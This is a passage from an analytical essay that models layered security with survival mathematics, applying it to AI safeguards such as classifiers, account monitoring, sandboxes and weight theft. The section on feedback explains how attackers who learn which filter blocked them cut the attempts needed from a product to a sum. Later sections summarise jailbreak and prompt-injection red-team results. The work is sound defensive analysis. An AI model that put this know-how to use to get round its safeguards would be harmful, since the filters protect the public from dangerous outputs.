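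Every leaf needs a rate, and experts often find it easier to supply a probability of success within some period. Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, convert a probability p of success within time t into a rate by reversing the exponential formula:

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

Under the exponential assumption, a step with a 25% chance of success within ten hours has a success rate of 0.029 per hour and a mean completion time of 35 hours. The assumption also implies, as they note, that an attacker with unlimited time always succeeds, but some steps may be impossible for a given attacker.

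Other researchers use fixed durations. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) gives an example with three steps that take 3, 15 and 1 units of time. An attacker can succeed by doing the 3-unit and 15-unit steps in parallel, which takes 15 units, or by doing the 15-unit step and then the 1-unit step, which takes 16. A security team can compare the shorter time with its own response time, but it doesn't measure how likely the attack is.

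### A route around the layers

An OR gate at the top of the tree represents an attack that avoids the layers altogether. Somebody might steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the company's filters. Suppose that this takes 1,000 days on average, with a constant hazard, and that attackers pursue it alongside the four layers in sequence of the running example. With a rate μ = 0.001 per day for the theft, the probability of a breach by either route is

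F(t) = 1 − e^(−μt) × [1 − F₄(t)]

where F₄(t) is the Erlang probability for the four layers.

The mean time to a breach falls from 400 days to 317, and the risk over a year rises from 49.5% to 65%. The 30-day risk rises more than a hundredfold, from 0.027% to 2.98%, even though the theft is ten times harder than breaching any single layer. Almost all of the early risk now comes from the theft. A fifth layer would reduce the 30-day risk only to 2.96%, while making the theft take twice as long would roughly halve it.

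Arnold and colleagues found something similar in a smaller case, in which a student wants to steal an exam paper by hacking, burglary or talking to the lecturer. The school can buy safe deposit boxes, which make a stolen key useless, or forbid staff to send exams by email, which closes the route through the mail server. Over a 12-hour day, the email ban reduces the risk by a third, more than the boxes do. The durations are guesses, but the ranking makes sense, since closing a quick route can reduce risk more than adding protection to a slow one.

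### Sorting the layers of an AI system

The filters around a model's answer nearly always act on the same attempt. This is easy to miss because engineers also describe such filters as being in sequence. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) use the phrase in *STACK* for safeguards that a harmful request must bypass one after another. The request does meet them in order, within seconds, but the attacker doesn't complete one stage and then move on to the next. Each new request starts again at the first filter. The Erlang formula is wrong for this arrangement and greatly underestimates the early risk.

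An attempt can be a whole conversation. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, considers attacks that build up gradually over a conversation. It estimates that such an attack has a 30% chance of getting past a filter that judges the meaning of messages and a 15% chance of getting past a component that tracks the conversation as a whole. If the two are independent, 4.5% of attacks get past both. An attacker makes fewer attempts in a day when each one is a conversation, so each filter delays a breach for longer than it would with the same percentages on single messages.

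Layers are in sequence when breaching one gives access to the next and the attacker keeps that access. An attacker might first need an account with permission to use a model's restricted abilities, then a way past the filters, and then, if the aim is to make an agent attack other computers, a way out of the sandbox. Controls outside the AI system, such as those on the materials for a biological weapon, often come later.

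Whether these layers are in sequence depends on what the attacker can prepare. A group that can study a sandbox in a public copy of the same software doesn't have to get an account first. It can work on both layers side by side and combine the results later. Two layers may therefore be in sequence for an individual but side by side for a well-staffed group, so the same safeguards would fail sooner against the group even if its members were no more skilled.

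Account monitoring is harder to place. If a single answer can cause the harm, monitoring that flags the account the next day isn't a layer against it, although a ban may prevent the next harmful answer. If the attacker needs dozens of answers over several weeks, they must evade monitoring the whole time. A ban may also send the attacker back to the beginning, so the model needs to include repair.

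Human review does not add a layer if the reviewers see only what the software has flagged. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates three detectors followed by analysts who see only flagged traffic and confirm 90% of the real attacks they are shown. When the analysts review all alerts instead of 12% of them, detection falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. They can dismiss a real attack but cannot catch one that the software missed, so a reviewed system fails if either the software or the analyst fails. Review does reduce the rate of false alarms that lead to action, from 12.6% to 0.7%. The simulation uses invented parameters and assumes that the automatic response to an unreviewed alert always works, which biases the comparison against human review. Analysts would add a layer if they also checked a sample of unflagged traffic.

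Getting the arrangement wrong can matter more than getting the rates wrong. Suppose a company has six safeguards: an account check, four filters on each request, and a sandbox. An attacker has to pass the account check, then the filters, then the sandbox. If the account check, the filters as a group, and the sandbox each hold for 100 days on average, there are three stages and the chance of a breach within 30 days is 0.36%. An analyst who counted six stages of 100 days each would put that chance at one in 1.3 million, too low by a factor of about 4,600.

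### When the attacker can tell which layer held

A chain of filters is strong because an attacker normally learns very little from a failed attempt. Someone guessing at random needs 10,000 tries on average to open a lock with four dials of ten digits each. If each dial clicks at the right digit, they need an average of ten tries per dial, or 40 in all.

Filters work the same way if two conditions hold. The attacker has to be able to tell which layer blocked an attempt, and has to be able to keep whatever worked against the earlier layers while trying something new on the next. Without feedback the expected number of attempts is a product:

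1/m₁ × 1/m₂ × … × 1/mₖ

With feedback and lasting progress it becomes a sum:

1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/mₖ

When four filters that each miss 10% of attempts become layers in sequence, the expected number of attempts needed to breach them falls from 10,000 to 40. At 100 attempts a day, the expected time falls from 100 days to less than ten hours. The number of attempts is now a sum of four waiting times, as in the Erlang model, but each stage lasts only a few hours on average.

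McKenzie and colleagues demonstrated the danger on AI safeguard pipelines by raising the attack success rate on a set of clearly harmful requests from 0% to 71%.

Even vague feedback saves the attacker most of the attempts. If the attacker can tell only whether one of the first two filters or one of the last two blocked the request, each pair takes 100 attempts on average, for a total of 200 instead of 10,000. But if the change that gets a request past the output filter makes the input filter more likely to catch it, the attacker loses some earlier progress at each step, and the true number of attempts lies between the sum and the product.

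A company can withhold some of this information by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request. But honest users then can't tell whether to rephrase a question or give up.

The company can also choose filters that depend less on secrecy. Against an attacker without feedback, one filter that misses one attempt in 10,000 is as good as four that each miss one in ten. An attacker with feedback still needs 10,000 attempts to beat the single filter, but only 40 to beat the four. Four filters that miss 50%, 20%, 10% and 1% also miss one attempt in 10,000 together, but an attacker with feedback needs 117 attempts, 100 of them for the strongest filter. Several weak filters may be much cheaper to build than one very good one, but they match its strength only while the attacker has to beat them all on the same attempt.

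## Repair: what changes when a breached layer is restored

The Erlang model's second premise is that a breached layer stays breached, so an attacker never has to breach the same layer twice. In practice, companies retrain classifiers, ban accounts and rebuild sandboxes. Frequent repairs can delay a full breach far more than extra layers do, but only under conditions that the layers around AI models often don't meet.

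### Adding resets to the chain

We can draw the model as a chain of states, numbered by how many layers have failed:

0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4

The attacker starts in state 0, moves up one state at a time at rate λ, and causes a breach on reaching state 4. The time to cross any such chain of exponential stages has a phase-type distribution. A reset is a repair that restores every failed layer and returns the attacker to state 0. Suppose resets occur at a constant rate μ from each of the partly breached states 1, 2 and 3.

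To find the mean time to a breach, divide the time into runs. A run starts with all the layers standing and ends with a reset or a breach. Resets in state 0 would change nothing, so we can let them happen there too. At each stage, the layer fails before the next reset with probability λ/(λ + μ). Exponential times are memoryless, so this holds afresh at every stage, and a run ends in a breach with probability

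p = (λ/(λ + μ))ᵏ

It takes 1/p runs on average to produce a breach. Each run contains exactly one reset unless it ends in a breach, which makes 1 − p resets per run on average. Since resets come at the rate μ, the average run must last (1 − p)/μ. Multiplying the number of runs by their length gives

mean time to breach = (1 − p)/(μp) = ((1 + μ/λ)ᵏ − 1)/μ

*First passage times under frequent stochastic resetting* (Linn and Lawley, 2023) and *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe* (Wang and Lu, 2026) give the first form for any process interrupted by random resets, and only p depends on the process.

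When μ is very small, (1 + μ/λ)ᵏ is close to 1 + kμ/λ, and the formula reduces to the Erlang mean of k/λ. In the running example, that is 400 days, and a fifth layer without resets would add 100 days. With four layers, a reset every 100 days on average raises the mean to 1,500 days, one every 30 days raises it to about 10,500, and one every ten days raises it to 146,400, or about 400 years.

The same ten-day resets also help against four attackers who work on the layers in parallel, raising the mean time to breach from 208 days to 10,000. Wang and Lu study a similar case, in which a collector draws coupons at random until the set is complete. With 50 kinds of coupon, this takes about 225 draws on average. Adding one more kind, which wipes out the collection when drawn, raises the average to 2,550.

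Resets do not delay the breach of a single layer. With k = 1, the formula gives 1/λ for any μ, because there is no partial progress to undo. In AI systems, a chain of filters that screen the same request behaves like one layer, so the same result applies. A company that patches its filters after a breach makes the next breach harder but does not delay the first.

### Why the Erlang shape disappears

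With a reset every ten days on average, the probability of a breach within a year falls from 49.5% to 0.23%. Within the first 30 days it falls only from 0.027% to 0.0056%, because there is less progress to undo. Repair therefore mostly prevents late breaches, after the early period in which layering gives most of its protection.

Without resets, the hazard keeps rising as the attacker becomes more likely to have reached the last layer. With resets, the probability that the attacker is at the last layer settles at about 0.07% after a few weeks, and the hazard then stays at about 0.0007% per day. A constant hazard means an exponential distribution, and in the example, one with the same mean gives the probability of a breach by any day to within 0.02 percentage points, even though the layers still fail independently and at the same rates as before.

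Linn and Lawley prove that this happens to a very wide class of processes as resets become frequent. The finishing time is made up of many failed runs followed by one that succeeds unusually fast. In the running example, the successful run lasts 36 days on average, although four layers normally take 400 days. *Time of appearance of a large gap in a dynamic Poisson point* (2025) states the general condition that the influence of the system's past must fade much faster than the rare event arrives. Here it fades in about ten days, and the breach takes 400 years.

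Repairs can have this effect without restoring everything at once. Golovastova (2020), in *Asymptotic reliability analysis of the system with N working elements*, studies a machine with spare parts and a repairer who fixes one part at a time. The machine's lifetime is again nearly exponential if repairs are fast enough.

Without repairs, a year with no breach cuts the expected time remaining from 400 days to 187, because the attacker has probably made progress. With regular repairs, the expected time remaining after such a year is still about 146,400 days. Regular repairs also make it hard to infer the number of layers from a record of breaches, since four repaired layers and one very strong layer produce almost the same pattern.

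Regular resets delay a breach longer than random ones, which sometimes leave a long gap. If the company restored the layers exactly every ten days, the mean time to breach would be about 2.6 million days, 18 times as long as with random resets at the same average rate.

Resets slow this search because Erlang times vary relatively little, but they may speed up a search that can get lost for a very long time. Linn and Lawley mention a particle that wanders at random along a line. Its average time to reach its target is infinite, but becomes finite if the particle is repeatedly returned to the start. An attacker who has spent months on a hopeless idea might likewise benefit from having to start over.

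### What the 400 years assume

The 400-year figure holds only if somebody notices a partial breach, the repair restores every layer, and the attacker is no better the second time. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time gives very different results, with resets still coming every ten days on average.

| Effect of the resets | Mean time to breach |
|---|---|
| Every failed layer restored | 146,400 days |
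| Half of the resets fail | 25,900 days |
| None until two layers have failed | 25,400 days |
| None until three layers have failed | 3,400 days |
| First layer stays down once it has failed | 13,400 days |
| First two layers stay down once they have failed | 1,400 days |
| Attacker loses access but can repeat each successful method in a day | 464 days |
| No resets | 400 days |

The 464-day row is the most worrying. Changing a stolen password removes the attacker's access, but if the trick used to steal it still works, the attacker soon gets the new one. To gain anything like 400 years, the company has to stop the trick from working as well as remove the attacker's access.

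Unreliable resets may also not be worthwhile. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares resetting a system as a precaution with waiting for signs of an intrusion. Reset reliability is a key factor in that choice, but even a perfectly reliable reset doesn't always justify acting early, because resets and false alarms have downsides too.

Averages make it easy to overlook attackers who are never detected. Suppose one attacker in ten is never detected and therefore never reset. The mean time to a breach across all attackers drops only from 146,400 days to 131,800, but the chance that a given attacker causes a breach within a year rises from 0.23% to 5.2%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the undetected tenth, so responding faster to the other attackers would hardly reduce it.

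*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models defences that only have to delay intruders until someone detects them, after which the defender repairs everything. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes 20 attempts on average to beat and stays beaten until the attacker is discovered, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being discovered. Lohn puts the chance that at least one attacker gets through at less than 5%.

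That calculation assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts. If the number varies between attackers, as the model's geometric distribution implies, the chance is about 99%, because some attackers get lucky at several defences and finish before anyone is likely to notice them. The paper's main conclusion still holds, since 22 defences would bring the risk back below 5%, and a modest number of extra defences can still offset a huge increase in attackers. But a detection model that uses average times will greatly underestimate the risk.

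### Latent failures and test intervals

Safety engineers have a standard way of dealing with failures that nobody notices. A latent failure leaves a system apparently working and comes to light only when somebody tests the failed part or needs it. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is an example. If a part fails at the rate λ, and a test every τ days finds and repairs any failure, then the part is down for an average fraction of the time equal to

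1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) ≈ λτ/2

The approximation holds when λτ is small. A failure then falls halfway between two tests on average, so it stays hidden for half the interval. A layer with a failure rate of 0.01 per day is down 4.8% of the time if the company tests it every 10 days, 14% if every 30 days, and 73% if once a year.

An AI company can test its layers by sending them known attacks. This will quickly reveal a classifier that a software update has accidentally switched off, but may miss a jailbreak that isn't in the test set. Suppose a layer fails at a rate of 0.01 per day and the tests can reveal 90% of its failures. The remaining failures come at 0.001 per day, and after a year there is a 31% chance that at least one has happened and gone unnoticed. Only a wider range of tests would lower that chance, because running the same tests every hour instead of every month would still miss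 these failures.

### The Cut-The-Rope game

A defender who can't see the attacker also has to decide where to look. *Cut-The-Rope* (Rass, König and Panaousis, 2019) models this choice as a game. The attacker is already somewhere inside a computer network and moves step by step towards a valuable target, leaving a trail of hidden ways back in, the "rope". At fixed intervals, the defender inspects one point, for instance by changing its passwords or reinstalling the machine. If the trail runs through that point, the inspection cuts it, and the attacker falls back to just before the cut. Inspecting a point the attacker hasn't reached has no effect. The defender picks points at random, with probabilities chosen to minimise the attacker's best chance of reaching the target.

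Partial resets of this kind can still delay a breach considerably. If the defender in the running example inspects one of the first three layers, picked at random, every ten days on average, the mean time to a breach is 40,400 days, more than a quarter of the figure for full resets. Always inspecting the first layer would do better if every attacker had to come through it. In the game, however, the attacker may have started further in, and inspecting a layer behind that starting point has no effect.

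The original game assumes that the attacker takes a Poisson-distributed number of steps between inspections. Rass, König and colleagues (2023), in *Game-theoretic APT defense*, add a version in which the defender returns at random and the steps differ in difficulty. The time to finish a path is then a sum of exponential times with unequal rates. To turn it into an Erlang distribution, they replace the success probabilities of the steps with their geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of all n. This leaves the chance of succeeding at every step unchanged. If λ is the resulting common rate and λ_D is the rate of the defender's visits, the attacker completes n steps before the next visit with probability

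(λ/(λ + λ_D))ⁿ

This is the same expression as p in the mean-time formula, with the defender's visits as the resets.

The averaging isn't necessary, because one can multiply the separate probabilities λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ_D). It also overstates the attacker's chance of success, which for a defender is an error on the safe side. The four unequal layers used earlier last 10, 40, 100 and 250 days on average. With a visit every ten days on average, the attacker's true chance of passing all four between visits is one in 2,860, but the geometric mean of the rates gives one in 1,920.

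The paper's more serious problem is that it sets the rate to 1/q, where q is the averaged chance of success per unit of time, so harder steps take less time than easier ones in the model. The rate should be roughly q.

The advice on where to inspect may be more robust than the probabilities. In experiments with the original version of the game, Rass and colleagues found that changing the assumed attack rate had a large effect on the estimated chance of losing the target but little effect on the best places to inspect. This helps because the rate is usually a guess. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used the game to advise AI hacking agents and assumed that the attacker takes two steps per inspection. Their agents' success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9% over 44 runs, which suggests that the advice was useful but doesn't test the assumed speed. If inspections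 came at random, an attacker moving at that speed would complete a four-step path between two inspections about one time in five.

### Hosted models and released weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a layer for all its users at once, as Anthropic did with its new classifier in June 2026. That classifier blocks one technique over 99% of the time, but the mean-time formula uses a different quantity, the number of days the layer stayed breached. That period starts when an attacker first gets through, which may be long before anybody reports it.

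Finding a failure sooner can therefore delay a breach more than fixing it faster. Suppose a company takes 60 days on average to learn that a layer has failed and three more to restore everything. Treating the total as one exponential delay gives a mean time to breach of about 2,760 days in the running example. Cutting the repair time from three days to one raises this to 2,900 days, while cutting the discovery time from 60 days to 30 raises it to 8,700. So rewarding outsiders who report jailbreaks may delay a breach more than a faster engineering team would.

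The developer of a hosted model can avoid one long delay in repair, because users don't have to install the patch. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the repair of ordinary software, where developers write a patch and users then install it. Developers had a patch ready before the flaw became public in 78% of cases. Installation was much slower. For about half of the flaws, it took roughly 100 days for half of the affected systems to adopt the patch. Lohn and Jackson represent this with an exponential delay averaging 144 days. If each reset in the running example were delayed that long, the layers would last only about 1,040 days on average.

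Some of an attacker's progress is permanent even when the model is hosted. Banning an account doesn't delete answers its owner has saved, and rebuilding a sandbox doesn't bring back data an agent has already sent elsewhere. For harms that build up over many answers, the table rows in which some layers stay down are more realistic than the first row.

Once a model's weights are released or stolen, the developer can't restore safeguards on the copies that other people hold. It can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to install it. They can run the old version without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing, so several layers disappear together and the repair rate μ is zero for all of them. Only layers outside the AI system, such as controls on dangerous materials, can still be repaired.

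Theft also limits how much repair can reduce the risk for a model that is still hosted. In the earlier example of weight theft alongside the four layers, the risk of a breach within a year was 65%. Resetting the layers every ten days lowers it to 31%. Even continuous repair could hardly lower it further, because almost all the remaining risk comes from theft.

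## The constant-rate assumption and the record of real intrusions

The Erlang model's third premise is that a layer's hazard stays constant while the layer is under attack. Repair is consistent with this premise, since a restored layer starts again with the same hazard. Computer security researchers have compared the premise with data on break-ins by students, malware alarms from a quarter of a million computers, and attacks on decoy machines. The hazard pooled across many targets is clearly not constant. It is harder to tell whether a single target's hazard is constant, because pooling targets with different constant hazards also produces a hazard that falls over time.

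### Students as attackers

The main evidence for constant rates is an experiment in which 12 pairs of students attacked a computer system and made 59 successful intrusions. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposed that such an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed. In the standard attack phase, they succeed much more often, and the times between intrusions in this phase were consistent with an exponential distribution. In the innovative attack phase, success becomes rarer again. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any success in the learning phase to luck.

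Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the traditional methods of reliability engineering might apply to security, but their data give this only limited support. A sample of 59 intrusions is enough to estimate the average time between them to within about 13%, but it can rule out only large departures from an exponential distribution. The students were also breaking into one system repeatedly, whereas the attacker in the Erlang model meets a new layer at each stage. If every new layer requires a new learning phase, the hazard starts low at each stage. If a layer withstands all the standard methods, the hazard from then on will be lower than the rate measured in the middle phase.

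The constant-rate assumption fits best when an attacker already knows this kind of safeguard and tries familiar methods with similar odds of success, which is close to blind trial and error.

### Malware alarms

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) used far more data, covering 203,025 detected intrusions on 261,757 computers over almost three years. An exponential distribution did not describe the intrusion times well. The time to a computer's first intrusion best fitted a Pareto distribution, whose survival function falls as a power of time. This is much slower than an exponential decline, so some computers last far longer than the average would suggest. The times between later intrusions best fitted a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and they became shorter with each successive intrusion on a computer.

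The records come from malware alarms, so they describe mostly untargeted attacks on ordinary computers. A user who opens unsafe attachments will set off more alarms than a careful colleague. But an attacker who spends months on one chosen target tries not to trigger alarms, and a successful attack may never appear in the data.

The Erlang model also measures time differently from the alarm records. In the model, a stage begins when an attacker starts work on a layer. An alarm record shows when malware was detected but not when anyone began trying, so a computer with no alarms for two years may have resisted a long attack or may never have faced one. Holm's results are therefore strong evidence against giving every computer the same constant rate, but weak evidence about how the hazard changes during one determined attack.

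### Attacks on decoys

A honeypot is a decoy computer that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, so nearly all its traffic comes from attackers. Kaâniche, Alata and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Analysis and Statistical Modeling of Attack Processes based on Honeypots*, studied 816,476 attacks on 14 groups of decoys around the world. For the five busiest groups, they tested several distributions for the time between attacks. The exponential fitted badly, but a mixture of a Pareto and an exponential distribution fitted well at all five.

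The overall rate of attack also varied over time. Attacks from British addresses made up only 3.7% of the total, but changes in their number accounted for 94% of the variation in the number of attacks from all countries. Attackers in different places were evidently active at the same times.

These decoys only imitated real services, so nobody could take control of them. The study therefore measured how often attacks arrived, not how long a safeguard lasted, and irregular arrivals needn't make the time to a breach irregular. If each attack has the same one-in-10,000 chance of success, independent of the others, the short and long gaps largely average out before the first success. The waiting time is then close to exponential, provided the gaps have a finite mean and the overall attack rate doesn't drift. Independence is doubtful, because a thousand attacks may amount to one attempt if they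 all come from a single program trying the same vulnerability everywhere.

### Why a pooled hazard falls

Suppose that 1,000 companies each have one layer under attack. Half of the layers are weak, with a rate of 0.019 per day, and half are strong, with a rate of 0.001. The average rate is 0.01 per day, as in the running example, and no layer ever changes. The fraction still standing at time t is

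S(t) = ½e^(−0.019t) + ½e^(−0.001t)

| Day | Weak layers standing | Strong layers standing | Pooled hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.00% |
| 30 | 283 | 485 | 0.76% |
| 100 | 75 | 452 | 0.36% |
| 200 | 11 | 409 | 0.15% |
| 365 | 0 | 347 | 0.10% |

The pooled hazard falls by nine-tenths within a year because the weak layers fail first and leave the strong ones behind. Each strong layer has the same hazard on day 365 as on the day it went up. An analyst who saw only the last column could wrongly conclude that layers become harder to break as they age, or that attackers give up.

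This happens in any pool of constant but unequal rates. The pooled hazard at time t is the average rate among the targets still standing:

h(t) = E[λe^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)]

where E means the average over all the targets in the original pool. Differentiating gives

h′(t) = −(variance of λ among the targets still standing at t)

A variance is never negative, so the pooled hazard can never rise, and it falls for as long as the surviving targets differ.

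Pooling can even produce Holm's Pareto distribution exactly. Suppose that the computers' rates follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves that includes the Erlang, with a density proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ). Averaging e^(−λt) over these rates gives

S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

which is a Pareto distribution with the hazard a/(b + t). Every computer in this pool has a constant rate, yet the times to first intrusion are Pareto. Holm's finding for first intrusions is therefore compatible with constant rates on individual computers, though it doesn't show that they have them.

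The shortening gaps might also come from pooling. In the two-group example, suppose that each company restores its layer to its original strength after every failure. The chance that a layer fails within 100 days is 47%. Among the layers that do, nine in ten are weak, and the chance of another failure within 100 days of repair is 77%. After two such quick failures, the chance of a third is 84%. The chance rises even though no layer gets weaker, because the layers that fail quickly are mostly the ones that were weak from the start.

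The log-normal gaps are harder to explain as the result of pooling computers with different constant rates. The hazard of such a pool can only fall, whereas a log-normal hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. If the log-normal fit is right even for short gaps, something about the individual computers must have changed after an intrusion. For example, cleaning up after an alarm may protect a computer for a while.

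Comparing repeated failures of the same target can separate changes in that target from differences between targets. If each computer had a constant intrusion rate, then among computers with exactly five intrusions during the study, the first gap should be as long on average as the fifth, even if the rates differed between computers. The reason is the same as why the burglar's hard locks took equal times. If the later gaps are shorter even in this group, the computers became easier to break into. First failures alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because each target has only one.

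The distinction affects what a company should do. If layers harden with age, leaving an old one in place may be wise. If the surviving layers were stronger from the start, waiting won't improve a weak one, although in the example a layer that has stood for 200 days has a 97% chance of being strong.

### Three ways into one component

An attacker's tools can also produce a mixture of waiting times. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) modelled attacks on industrial control systems at Idaho National Laboratory and divided the time to compromise one component into three processes.

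1. The attacker has a ready-made tool for a known hole. This takes one working day on average.
2. There is a known hole but the attacker has no tool for it, and must find or write one. Each try takes 5.8 days on average.
3. No known hole is usable, so the attacker waits for a new one or looks for it. This takes 21 days on average for an expert and 193 for a novice.

Only the third process has a constant rate. McQueen and colleagues chose this partly because earlier research on operating systems could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. For the first process they used a beta distribution, which has a maximum time. For the second they used a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2, which is an Erlang distribution with two stages averaging 2.9 days each. They chose it for its shape, because writing a tool always takes some time, and did not claim that the work has two stages.

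The chance that an attacker has a ready-made tool is 1 − e^(−vm/9447), where v is the number of known holes in the component, m is the number of tools the attacker has, and 9,447 is the number of known holes in a public database at the time. The paper sets m at 50 for a novice and 450 for an expert. If a component has 19 known holes, an expert has a 60% chance of having a suitable tool and needs 2.9 days on average. The hazard depends on which process the attacker is in, so a component that has gone unbreached for several weeks has probably not been attacked by anyone with the right tool.

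In this model, a partial clean-up delays a skilled attacker only a little. Engineers in the case study improved a small control system and cut the number of serious holes that a scanner found by 86%, but the most exposed component still had 11 of its 19 holes. The estimated time to compromise that component rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 days for an expert, and from 13.2 to 15.2 days for a beginner. The paper gives the overall increase as 13% to 30%, although its figures for a novice, 55.5 and 79.1 days, imply 43%. Removing the last 11 holes would have raised the expert's time to 21 days.

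McQueen and colleagues say that they had not validated these estimates. They set the mean of the first process "somewhat arbitrarily", partly from the student experiment, where a pair needed about four hours per intrusion. Later researchers have updated several of the parameters, as Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023) describe. Although the numbers may be poor, the distinction between a known hole and an undiscovered one also applies to AI safeguards. An attacker with a working jailbreak needs hardly any time, so a constant rate is easier to justify for a layer whose known weaknesses the company has already fixed.

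### What pooled rates do to the Erlang calculation

Mixed rates make λ hard to choose. Suppose a company has four layers in sequence, each independently weak or strong with equal probability, at the two rates in the 1,000-company example. The pooled mean time to failure is 526 days per layer. An analyst could set λ to 1/526 or to the average rate, 0.01.

| Calculation | Breach within 30 days | Breach within 365 days |
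|---|---|---|
| Exact, with mixed layers | 0.022% | 12% |
| Erlang, λ = 0.01 | 0.027% | 49.5% |
| Erlang, λ = 1/526 | 0.00004% | 0.6% |

The average rate works well for the first month but overestimates the risk over the year by a factor of four. The rate based on the mean time underestimates the risk at both dates, by a factor of about 500 in the first month. Strong layers account for most of the mean time, but weak layers cause nearly all the early breaches, so no single λ is accurate at both dates. The early risk would be higher still if all four layers were weak or strong together.

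### Repeated tests of AI models

Researchers have begun to apply survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to tests of AI safeguards, counting attempts instead of days. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 requests. An automated attacker pursued each request with up to ten strategies, each limited to ten turns of conversation, and stopped at the first success. If none succeeded, the request counted as censored, meaning that its time to first success is known only to be longer than the test.

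The survival curve comes from the Kaplan–Meier method. For each strategy number, the method divides the number of requests that succeeded at that point by the number that had not yet succeeded just before it, which gives the hazard. Multiplying the surviving fractions gives the survival function, without assuming anything about whether the hazard is constant. Ten strategies broke through on 85% of English-language requests to Qwen3-Next, 60% to Gemini 3 Flash and 44% to GPT-5.1, all 2025 models.

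The researchers repeated the tests in six other languages and measured the effect of language with a Cox model, which treats the hazard as a baseline multiplied by a factor for each language. They gave each request its own baseline and so compared languages only within the same request. This avoids the pooling problem, because an easy request can't make a language look weak. For GPT-5.1, no language differed clearly from English. For Gemini 3 Flash, three of the six raised the hazard, the most extreme by a factor of between 1.18 and 2.08. For Qwen3-Next, two languages lowered it, apparently because the agent used its tools badly in those languages and failed to finish the task. A low hazard can therefore reflect an incompetent model rather than a strong safeguard.

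GPT-5.1 failed on 78 of the 176 requests in English and on about half of the 176 in each of the other languages. If all the requests had been equally hard and the seven rounds of tests independent, fewer than two requests should have survived every round, but 40 did. Part of the excess arises because the attacker reused the same plans in every language, which made the rounds less independent. The rest suggests that some requests are much harder to get through than others.

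Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same slowdown over more attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that prompt injection in one test setting, without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With a constant chance of 17.8%, attackers would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt and nearly 100% long before the 200th. The 200-attempt figure implies a constant chance of 0.77% per attempt, 23 times lower, so the estimated rate depends on how many attempts the tester makes. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. In a coding environment the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts, so the rate also depends on where the model is working.

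*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two newer models and found that the attacks that succeeded did so within the first one or two steps, as one would expect if a minority of attacks face a weak spot and the rest face a much stronger defence. Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attacks even in the worst category, but the paper warns that at millions of interactions a day, the attacks that succeed still produce a steady stream of harmful outputs.

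None of these results shows that a safeguard hardens under attack. If someone sends the same request to an unchanged model many times, with the same settings and no memory between attempts, the chance of an unsafe answer is the same each time. This is one of the few cases where a constant hazard follows almost directly from the set-up. The curve pooled across requests will still flatten if that chance differs between them. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) likewise finds that the chance of failure per attempt varies widely between requests, so no single rate describes a model.

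It makes sense, then, to estimate a separate waiting time for each request, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes. Its method predicts a number of attempts that the model should get through without producing an unsafe answer, at a chosen confidence level such as 90%. But the rarest failures almost never appear in a test. If a request produces an unsafe answer once in a million attempts, ten attempts have a one-in-100,000 chance of revealing it.

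Attempts within a single conversation are not independent, and the hazard may behave differently there. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) followed nine models over 36,951 turns of conversation in which a user challenged an initially correct answer up to eight times. They timed the first wrong answer, which is not a safeguard failure, but the pressure on the model is similar. They found that the risk accelerated over the conversation, and that an abrupt change from one message to the next raised it sharply.

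They also found that conversations with more total drift were less likely to fail, and suggested that the models adapt. Selection could also explain this, because a conversation has to survive several turns to accumulate much drift, and by then many of the fragile ones have already failed.

The rate an attacker faces depends on the goal. An attacker who needs one particular dangerous answer faces the rate for that request, which may be far below the model's average. One who would accept any of 176 harmful results can try them all and will usually get through on one of the most weakly defended.

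## Rates that rise: learning, better tools and many attackers

As they work, attackers learn from failed attempts and acquire better tools, and more attackers may join them. Some of these changes need only a small correction to the Erlang formula, but others, especially the sharing of findings between attackers, remove most of the protection that layering gives.

### Rates that grow together

Suppose that the rate changes over time but is the same for every layer on any given day. Write λ(t) for the rate on day t and Λ(t), with a capital lambda, for the rate accumulated since the start:

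Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du

With a constant rate this is just λt. Now imagine a clock that runs faster when the rate is higher, so that it reads Λ(t) on day t. On this clock every layer has a hazard of exactly 1, whenever the attacker starts on it. The stages are again independent exponential times, and their sum has the Erlang distribution. The only change to the formula is that Λ(t), shortened here to Λ, replaces λt:

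F(t) = 1 − e^(−Λ) [1 + Λ + Λ²/2! + … + Λᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!]

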